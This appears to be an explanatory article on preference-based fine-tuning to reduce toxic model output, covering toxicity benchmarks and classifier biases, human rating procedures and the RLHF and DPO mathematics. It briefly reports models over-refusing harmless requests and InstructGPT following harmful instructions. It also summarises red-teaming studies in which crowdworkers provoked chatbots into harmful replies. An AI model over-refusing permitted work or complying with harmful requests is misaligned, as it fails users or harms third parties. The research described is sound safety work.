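# Preference-based fine-tuning for reducing toxic and unacceptable model outputs

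## What counts as toxic or unacceptable output, and how it is measured

Preference-based fine-tuning is a family of methods for changing a language model's behavior after its initial training. People, or sometimes other models, compare two or more answers to the same prompt and record which is better. A developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Developers use these methods to make models more useful and to reduce insults, hateful remarks, dangerous instructions and other unwanted output. How well the methods appear to work depends a good deal on what a researcher counts as unwanted output and how they measure it.

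### Base models, weights and APIs

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any sequence, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It generates text by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the end of the sequence and repeating the process. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities.

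To make a base model, developers pass a very large amount of text through the network, most of it from the web, and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Formally, training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the training text. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is kind, true or legal. Where a forum post goes on to abuse someone, abuse is the correct prediction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call this objective misaligned, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

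A model can produce toxic text even when only a small share of its training text is toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic toxicity scorer over the web pages on which OpenAI had trained its early model GPT-2, and 4.3% of the pages scored 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. At least 40,000 of the pages had circulated on a single Reddit forum that Reddit had restricted. The researchers then had five base models generate text without a prompt. For each model, the most toxic of 100 such texts scored above 0.5 on average.

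Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 13,000 training prompts for this step and introduced preference comparisons only afterwards. Both steps change the model's weights. An API lets a developer send text to a model on someone else's computers and get text back, but it does not by itself give the developer the weights. Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2's weights and could train it further, but they could reach the larger GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API.

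### Toxic wording, harmful help and product rules

Researchers often use "toxic", "harmful" and "unsafe" as if the words were interchangeable. They cover at least three different problems.

Toxic wording means insults, slurs, threats and obscenity. Most papers take their definition from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the Perspective API, a free online service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition suits newspaper comment sections, where publishers use the tool, but it is less reliable elsewhere. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxic content evidently keeps some readers in the discussion.

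Complying with a harmful request is unacceptable because of what the answer enables someone to do. A model can explain how to make a nerve agent, or how to cut a partner off from her friends, without using rude language. Ouyang and colleagues want models to be harmless, which they define broadly as causing no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. But the same answer can affect readers differently, which makes harm difficult to define by its effects. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a system that offers calming techniques in a clinic waiting room, where generic advice that would be fine elsewhere could deepen a patient's distress.

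Other content is unacceptable only in some products. An explicit sexual scene is ordinary output for a romance novelist's writing tool but a serious fault in a bank's customer assistant. The bank may also want its assistant to avoid giving investment tips or commenting on competitors. A public benchmark cannot settle such cases because each operator sets its own standard, and the operator has to write that standard down and test the model against it.

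Toxicity scores can be high for harmless text, such as a history lesson that quotes a slur, and close to zero for dangerous text, such as a politely worded nerve-agent recipe. A drop in toxic wording is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less willing to help with harmful requests, and no evidence that it follows other rules, such as those a bank sets for its chatbot.

### The RealToxicityPrompts test

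RealToxicityPrompts measures toxic wording in generated text, and for years it was the usual benchmark for research on detoxifying models. Gehman and colleagues built and ran it in five steps.

1. They took sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 million English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored each sentence with Perspective.
2. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. Toxic sentences are rare online, and a plain random draw would have turned up few of them.
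3. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half, about 12 tokens long, as the prompt. Some 22,000 of these openings were themselves toxic (a score of 0.5 or more) and about 77,000 were not.
4. They had each model continue each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens. The continuations differ because the model draws its tokens at random.
5. They scored every continuation with Perspective.

The main result is the expected maximum toxicity: take the highest score among the continuations of each prompt, then average those maxima over all prompts. With $N$ prompts, $k$ continuations each and $t_{ij}$ for the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$,

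$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le k} t_{ij}$$

Here is the calculation for two prompts and three continuations, with invented scores:

| Prompt | First score | Second score | Third score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When the neighbours came round, he" | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| "The recipe calls for two" | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.37, while the plain mean of the six scores is 0.20. Gehman and colleagues also report a toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. Here it is one in two.

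On the real test, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 after toxic openings and 0.52 after non-toxic ones. Half of the non-toxic openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The other four base models had similar results, even one set to write in the style of Wikipedia. These are worst-case figures, so someone who reads one continuation per prompt sees toxic text much less than half the time.

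Because the measure takes a maximum, it cannot fall as a researcher draws more continuations, so results from different settings are not comparable. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, report an average maximum of 0.591 for the largest GPT-2 variant they tested. They drew three continuations per prompt, used a setting under which the model nearly always picks its most probable token, and kept only 1,199 prompts from a subset known to provoke toxic text. Comparing their 0.591 with the 2020 figures therefore does not show which model is less toxic.

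### Human ratings, harmful-response rate and over-refusal

People can rate outputs instead of, or alongside, a classifier. Ouyang and colleagues used both methods on RealToxicityPrompts, and had contractors rate the quality of answers to ordinary customer prompts. Gehman and colleagues used human judgement to check Perspective's scores. Three of them read 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88%. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, agreement dropped to 80%, and the correlation between their judgements and the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Later work tends to quote the higher agreement figure. Saglam and Kalogerias, for instance, cite the 88% to support a 0.5 cut-off for generated text, although the 80% figure is more relevant because it was measured on generated text.

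To measure how often a model helps with harmful requests, researchers collect requests that a model should refuse and have a person or another model judge each answer. Neither of the previous two methods measures this well, because their prompts are half-sentences from web pages, which don't request anything. The harmful-response rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of requests. If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 200 requests, its rate is 15%. The rate depends on the difficulty of the requests, the number of attempts per request and the strictness of the judge. For example, the judge must decide how to classify an answer that opens with a warning and then gives half of the instructions.

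A model that refuses everything has a harmful-response rate of zero, so testers also measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. They usually measure it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Ramnauth and colleagues describe over-refusal as a persistent failure of current training methods, which often reduce risk by making models excessively cautious. When a harmful-response rate is published without an over-refusal rate, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model being less helpful.

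### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

A classifier such as Perspective learns from human-labelled examples which words tend to go with a toxic label. As a result, it misses contempt in polite language and flags harmless text that contains those words.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, measured both in 2024. They sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and compared the verdicts with the labels in four public datasets, each balanced between hateful and harmless text. Perspective's error rates were these:

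| Dataset | Kind of hate speech | Harmless text flagged | Hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | implicit, partly machine-written | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | implicit, written by people | 21.8% | 55% |
| HateXplain | explicit, short | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Civil Comments | explicit, long | 3.3% | 20.9% |

One of the ToxiGen sentences claims a direct correlation between the melanin in a person's skin and that person's worth, without using a slur or naming a group. The 75.4% figure needs a caveat because machines wrote part of ToxiGen, but Perspective also missed more than half of the implicit hate that people had written. Some of the failure comes from the cut-off, which loses information by turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts. On ToxiGen, a randomly chosen hateful text scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Other services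 flagged too many harmless texts. Google's separate text moderation product marked 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people as toxic, when only 200 were.

The audit's main results do not cover dialect, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews older evidence on it. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators applied that label less often when told a tweet's likely dialect, which suggests that the people who made the training data were partly responsible for the bias. Sap and colleagues later found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic, so human ratings can have the same bias as the classifiers. *A Comprehensive View of the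 Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested Perspective, the open-source Detoxify models and other tools on tweets, YouTube text and transcribed interviews, and still found the bias in most of them.

These errors bias evaluations of fine-tuned models in predictable ways. A model that has learned to express prejudice politely will appear detoxified, and one that writes in African American English or merely mentions that somebody is gay may appear more toxic than it is.

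The score is also hard to interpret as a probability. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) explain that Jigsaw normalises scores against a collection in which half of the texts are toxic. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as the probability that a text is toxic, but that probability falls when toxic text is rarer. If a score of 0.9 is exactly right for Jigsaw's collection, the odds that a text is toxic are nine to one. In web text where 3% of documents are toxic, the odds become 9 × 3 to 97, or a probability of about 22%. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of an input, which is enough for a 20-token continuation but can miss toxicity later in a chat answer.

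### The end of the Perspective API

Perspective is still running as of early October 2026, but it will stay active only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with migration.

The loss of Perspective will affect much of the published evidence. A 2026 survey by Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which apply it to evaluating language models. Results from different times were already hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, which moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts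 by 49%. An apparent improvement between two papers could therefore come from the classifier alone. Saglam and Kalogerias dealt with this by rerunning and rescoring every method they compared, which will no longer be possible with Perspective from January.

No single tool replaces Perspective. Detoxify is open and anyone can keep a copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, it also scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and has thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, which developers also use as filters in live products, take a written policy as part of their input. Researchers can therefore test for harmful help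 or violations of one product's rules as well as rudeness, but two laboratories with different policies will get different numbers for the same model.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels for new evaluations where possible, and otherwise using calibrated open-weight classifiers and stating their versions. They have also archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive preserves a baseline for those texts, but researchers cannot use it to score a new model's continuations.

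## How people judge model outputs for harm

Preference comparisons don't define harm, so what a model can learn about harm from thousands of them depends on which prompts the judges saw, what they were instructed to prioritize, and who the judges were.

### From prompt to record

Ouyang and colleagues describe the process in detail for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Most of their prompts came from customers who used the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI warned users that it might train on what they wrote. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from each customer and filtered out personal information. Contractors wrote the rest, about 6,600 of the 33,200 prompts that the team used to train on comparisons.

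The team then had its own models produce four to nine answers to each prompt. Most came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

A contractor read the prompt, then rated the answers one at a time, giving each a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality and a series of yes-or-no labels, such as whether it contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties for answers of similar quality. An earlier version of the form also asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because contractors had to guess how somebody would use the text. Toxic sentences, for example, are harmful in a chatbot but can be useful to someone building a toxicity classifier.

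Only the judges' ranking was used to train the reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answer the judges would prefer. Each training example has a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes similar records at Anthropic, another AI developer. The label doesn't show why an answer lost. It may have been insulting, wrong or just too long.

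### Choosing, ranking and rating

A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine answers give 36. Ranking nine answers is much quicker for a contractor than judging 36 separate pairs, but the comparisons are not independent. If the contractor misjudges one of the nine answers, up to eight comparisons can be wrong.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. The choice is easy, but it favors one reply even when both are unacceptable. The interface therefore let workers indicate how strong their preference was, and the instructions asked them to pick a button near the middle when both replies had serious problems. The researchers excluded comparisons with the weakest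 preference from the data.

Judges can express more of their opinion when they rate each quality of an answer separately. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five scales, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Of the answers rated emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic. A single choice of the better answer would have merged the two opinions. Separate questions can also keep a judge's irritation at clumsy wording out of the safety verdict. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), people who check safety-training prompts in several languages rate naturalness and cultural fit apart from the safety label, and they can answer "Unsure" or skip an item.

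The drawback of ratings is that people use scales differently. One person may give a 3 where another would give a 4, and many people avoid the ends of a scale. Little direct evidence shows which format produces a less toxic model. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models and found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than a yes-or-no version of the same ratings. Some of that gap may be because the yes-or-no version had less data, since it left out every neutral rating.

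### What the instructions put first

When one answer is more helpful and another is safer, judges need instructions on which quality matters more. InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. They could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical or legal advice.

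Suppose a customer asks how to make a neighbour's dog ill without anyone noticing. Here are four invented answers and the order that a contractor might give them under each instruction:

| Answer | Rank with helpfulness first | Rank with harmlessness first |
|---|---|---|
| Gives working instructions | 1 | 4 |
| Declines and suggests ways to deal with the barking | 2 | 1 |
| Declines in one sentence | 3 | 2 |
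| Declines and insults the customer | 4 | 3 |

Four answers to a harmful request, one that gives working instructions and three that refuse, can be paired in six ways. Changing the raters' priority from helpfulness to harmlessness reverses the three comparisons that involve the instructions and leaves the other three unchanged. When helpfulness comes first, a reward model learns to score compliance above every refusal, and a polite refusal above a rude one. Training on such data can make a model more polite without making it less likely to help with harmful requests.

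Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that the models usually follow an instruction even when doing so could lead to harm. The team chose not to reward refusals because different applications carry different risks, and because rewarding refusals could make the models refuse too often. The change of priority between training and evaluation also means that the team evaluated InstructGPT by a standard it was not trained to meet. Its small improvement in toxicity is therefore a poor guide to what preference data can achieve when judges put harmlessness first.

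### Prompts written to draw out harm

Even if contractors had put harmlessness first, the reward model would have learned little about harm from InstructGPT's prompts. Contractors marked only 6.9% of the training prompts for comparisons as sensitive, and OpenAI counted sexual and political material as sensitive, as well as requests for something dangerous. A sensitive prompt also produces a comparison about harm only if the answers differ in harmfulness. If all of them are harmless, the contractor ranks them on style or accuracy. Suppose that 2% of prompts invite harm, and that a quarter of those receive both a harmful and a harmless answer. Then only one prompt in 200, or about 166 of the 33,200, produces a comparison about harm.

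*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke its models into harmful replies, a practice known as red teaming. Each worker wrote a short plan of attack and then chatted with the model, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Showing two replies doubled the worker's chances of getting a harmful one. The researchers also used the choices as comparisons to train a reward model, treating the reply the worker had not chosen as the better one.

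With this method, Bai and colleagues collected about 44,000 comparisons about harm, along with 118,000 about helpfulness from ordinary conversations. They did not define harm for the workers, who applied their own ideas of it. The researchers hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

When people choose the more harmful reply, the conversation continues from that reply. Later comparisons therefore come from conversations that have already turned harmful, and the reply recorded as "better" may only be the less bad of the two. Bai and colleagues concluded that their procedure was good for exploring bad behavior but probably not ideal for teaching good behavior, and that it had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend continuing from the better reply instead.

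### Sparrow's written rules

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave its judges much more specific questions. Its Sparrow chatbot answered factual questions and could show evidence from a web search. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules to train it. These included bans on making threats, claiming to have feelings and offering financial advice. The researchers drew on studies of online abuse and other harms, and consulted an in-house lawyer on the rules about professional advice. Their starting model was rarely harmful unless someone provoked it, so they could not just list the failures they had seen.

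In a task called adversarial probing, each participant received one rule, tried to make the chatbot Sparrow break it, and then recorded whether it had. In a separate task, participants chose the best of several replies. The researchers trained one reward model on these choices and another on the rule judgements. The second model takes a conversation and a rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule.

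The final evaluation used 18 of the rules, and participants got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations. Ordinary users, who mostly aren't trying to cause a violation, should see fewer violations. The 8% is also an average over the rules, and training did not help with those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers collected less data on these rules out of concern for the participants. They also suspect that people asked to choose the best reply sometimes chose one that broke a rule, since many of them had never worked with the rules.

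To find out whether specific rules improve the judgements, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with their starting model. In about half, participants tried to make it break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Two other people then rated each conversation against each rule. The raters agreed more often on whether the model had broken any specific harm rule than on whether it had been harmful in general.

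Training with specific rules also took less data. A classifier that checked each rule separately, trained on half of the data, ranked a random rule-breaking conversation above a random compliant one 81% of the time. A single classifier for all harm reached 77% with the full set. However, a fixed list of rules leaves gaps. At least 19 conversations from the general task contained harms that no rule covered, such as misinformation. On the other hand, participants in that task rarely thought to ask for financial advice, although their instructions listed it as an example.

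### How often judges agree

The published agreement figures measure different things:

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors with one another | Which answer is better? | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened contractors with one another | Which answer is better? | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | Which reply is more helpful, or more harmful? | about 63% |
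| Glaese and colleagues | Two raters of the same conversation | Did the model break any specific harm rule? | alpha 0.53 |
| Glaese and colleagues | Two raters of the same conversation | Was the model harmful in general? | alpha 0.37 |
| Ali and colleagues | Women with women, and men with men | How toxic is the answer? | alpha 0.38 for each |

Alpha here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The percentages need a similar adjustment, because two people who choose between two answers at random agree half the time if there are no ties. InstructGPT's 73% is therefore nearly halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and Anthropic's 63% is about a quarter of the way.

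The 63% figure is how often Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's own researchers, not with each other, on about 320 examples. The researchers suspected that these examples were an unusually poor sample. The percentages also do not measure agreement about harm alone, because both datasets include many comparisons that depend on helpfulness.

Low agreement can result from hard questions as well as careless work. When Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Dismissing people for low agreement would have removed some of the workers exploring difficult cases. Anthropic instead chose its regular workers for the quality and variety of their writing. OpenAI screened its contractors for agreement with its researchers, using a rough threshold of 75%, but the unscreened group agreed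 with one another slightly more often than the screened group did.

### Differences between groups of judges

Some disagreement among raters is linked to demographic group. In the survey by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, after adjustment for age, politics, ethnicity and country. Age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, although politics and ethnicity did affect ratings of emotional awareness. The survey's main table of significant differences lists none between Americans and Germans.

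These differences affect the trained model. Models that learned from women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models that learned from men's. But a judge's gender is a poor predictor of how that person will rate a given answer, because judges of the same gender disagreed a great deal with each other (alpha of 0.38 within each gender).

Two studies of AI-generated images found that judgments of harm differ between demographic groups, though their results may not transfer to text. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave images higher average harm scores than men did. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated the small panels that companies typically use by repeatedly drawing five judges from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black judges flagged 24 to 28 items for bias that the other panels passed as safe.

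A developer can detect such splits only by asking several people about the same answer. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, to save money. DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, has far more judgments per item. According to *SimBench* (2025), 173 people in the United States and India judged the safety of the conversations, with an average of 72 responses to each question. That is enough for a developer to distinguish an even split from a few careless answers.

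Majority voting discards the ratings of people who disagree with the majority. Ali and colleagues report that models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority verdicts. This difference may partly reflect the amount of training data, since about three people rated each answer and a vote turns their ratings into one training example.

### Whose preferences the data records

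Critics object that preference data reflects the opinions of a few paid workers and the people who instruct them, but is presented as human values. There is evidence for the part about the workers. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups at 22% each. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the 324 American crowdworkers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, and only one of the 115 who completed a demographic survey identified as Hispanic.

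The people who write the instructions may matter even more. In the example of the neighbour's dog, changing the priority reversed half of the comparisons, although the judge stayed the same. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this influence and describe others. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and settled borderline cases in a chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who were admitted from a waiting list that initially consisted of OpenAI employees.

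The preferences of the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data may be fairly typical. Contractors who had produced none of the data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. These results are good evidence that the models had not just learned the quirks of individuals. They are much weaker evidence about the preferences of the wider public, because the new contractors came from the same two agencies, and about judgments of harm, because few of the prompts involved harm.

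Another reply is to ask more people. In work at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about answers to everyday prompts for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, and found wide differences in values within every country. They also show why adding judges is not enough. A grieving person may want a religious or a secular answer, but judges can express that preference only if they see both. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer that reflected traditional values, or none that put security before self-expression. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The team used this method to collect more than 233,000 comparisons. The prompts concern values in daily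 life rather than safety, but the same limit applies to harm, because judges cannot choose a tactful refusal if they are not shown one.

Developers can also give more say to the people whom a harm affects. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the judgements of minority group members when a text concerns their group. *STAR* (2024) applies a related idea to red teaming by matching judges to the group in question and adding an arbitration step. Someone still has to decide which group a text concerns, but written rules make such decisions visible. A developer can also change the balance between rules later without collecting the judgements again. But as Glaese and colleagues point out, their method would enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, so it matters who controls the rules.

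Ouyang and colleagues also answer that they set out to show that training can fit a model to a particular group of people for a particular application, and never claimed to have captured human values. They think it is impossible to satisfy everyone at once. This answer is sufficient for a bank's customer assistant, because the bank can choose judges who will apply its standard. It is less satisfactory for a general-purpose assistant, whose users had no part in choosing the judges or writing their instructions.

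## How preference judgements change a model

Developers have two main ways to turn preference comparisons into changes to a model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons.

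Suppose a user types, "My flatmate has left his dishes in the sink again. Write him a note." A model fresh from supervised fine-tuning produces two notes:

- a civil note: "Could you wash your dishes tonight, please? I need the sink to cook."
- an abusive note: "Wash your dishes, you filthy pig."

A judge prefers the civil one.

### What comparisons add to example answers

If a developer ignored the abusive note and continued supervised fine-tuning on the civil one, the civil note would become more probable. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, the other answers would lose some probability in total, but nothing in this training would mark the abusive note as worse than the rest.

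Suppose the model writes a civil note 50% of the time, an abusive note 20% of the time and the single word "Dishes" 30% of the time. If training raises the civil note's share to 60% and the other two shrink in proportion, the abusive note falls only to 16%. In a real network, the abusive note could even become more likely, because the same weights produce both notes and they share several words.

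A comparison shows which answer training should move the model away from. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people can usually pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an expert one. When the model generates the answers, the comparisons also cover mistakes it actually makes.

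Rafailov and colleagues tested how much the rejected answers contribute. They fine-tuned a model that summarizes Reddit posts on the preferred summaries alone, and it did not improve significantly on the supervised model they started from. When they used DPO instead, which learns from both summaries in each pair, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning 73% of the time. Both results concern general quality, so they show that comparisons carry extra information, but not how much comparisons reduce abuse.

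### Training a reward model

To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a supervised model and replaced its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. The resulting model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$.

Judges supply choices, not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality score and that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

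$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores the civil note 1.2 and the abusive note −0.3. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge would choose the civil note about 82% of the time.

Training then penalizes the reward model according to how improbable it found the judge's actual choice. With $r_w$ for the score of the preferred answer, $r_l$ for the score of the rejected one, and natural logarithms throughout,

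$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

For the two notes the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. Other gaps would give these values:

| Civil score minus abusive score | Predicted chance that the judge picks the civil note | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The optimizer adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all comparisons. Pairs the model ranks wrongly have the steepest loss, so they change the weights most.

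For a prompt with $K$ ranked answers, Ouyang and colleagues divide the summed loss by the number of pairs, $K(K-1)/2$, so that a prompt with nine answers does not count six times as much as a prompt with four. When they first shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training answers so closely that it judged new ones less accurately. This happened because each of nine answers appears in eight pairs, so one pass in effect trained the model on it eight times. Processing all the pairs from a prompt in one step fixed the problem. It also reduced computation, because the model had to score nine answers instead of 36 pairs.

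The loss depends only on the gap between two scores. If a developer added 10 to every score, the predictions would stay the same, so a positive score does not mean that an answer is acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

The Bradley-Terry model also treats disagreement as noise around a single scale of quality. If 82% of judges choose the civil note, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.5. That gap fits both a population in which everyone hesitates a little and one in which 18% of people firmly prefer blunt notes. A single gap therefore cannot show differences between groups of judges, such as those that Ali and colleagues found between men and women.

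### The reinforcement learning objective and its KL penalty

The developer now freezes the reward model and trains the language model to earn high scores. If the score were all that counted, the ideal model would find the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and give it every time. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the supervised model:

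$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

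Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising a model as it moves away from the reference model. The reward model was trained on answers much like the reference model's, so its scores are unreliable for very different text. The penalty also keeps the answers varied. But it pulls the model back towards all of the reference model's behaviour, including its abusive outputs.

The trade-off is easier to see if all civil notes count as one answer and all abusive notes as another. Suppose the reference model writes civil notes 80% of the time and abusive notes 20% of the time, the rewards are +1 for civil and −1 for abusive, and $\beta$ is 1.

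| Share of abusive notes | Average reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3.3% | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Removing every abusive note gives a lower total than leaving a few, because removing the last few increases the penalty more than the reward.

### Why the abusive note never disappears

The best share can be calculated exactly. Rafailov and colleagues set out the derivation, which researchers knew before DPO. For one prompt, the objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's answers. Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

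$$-\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a set of probabilities if it added up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

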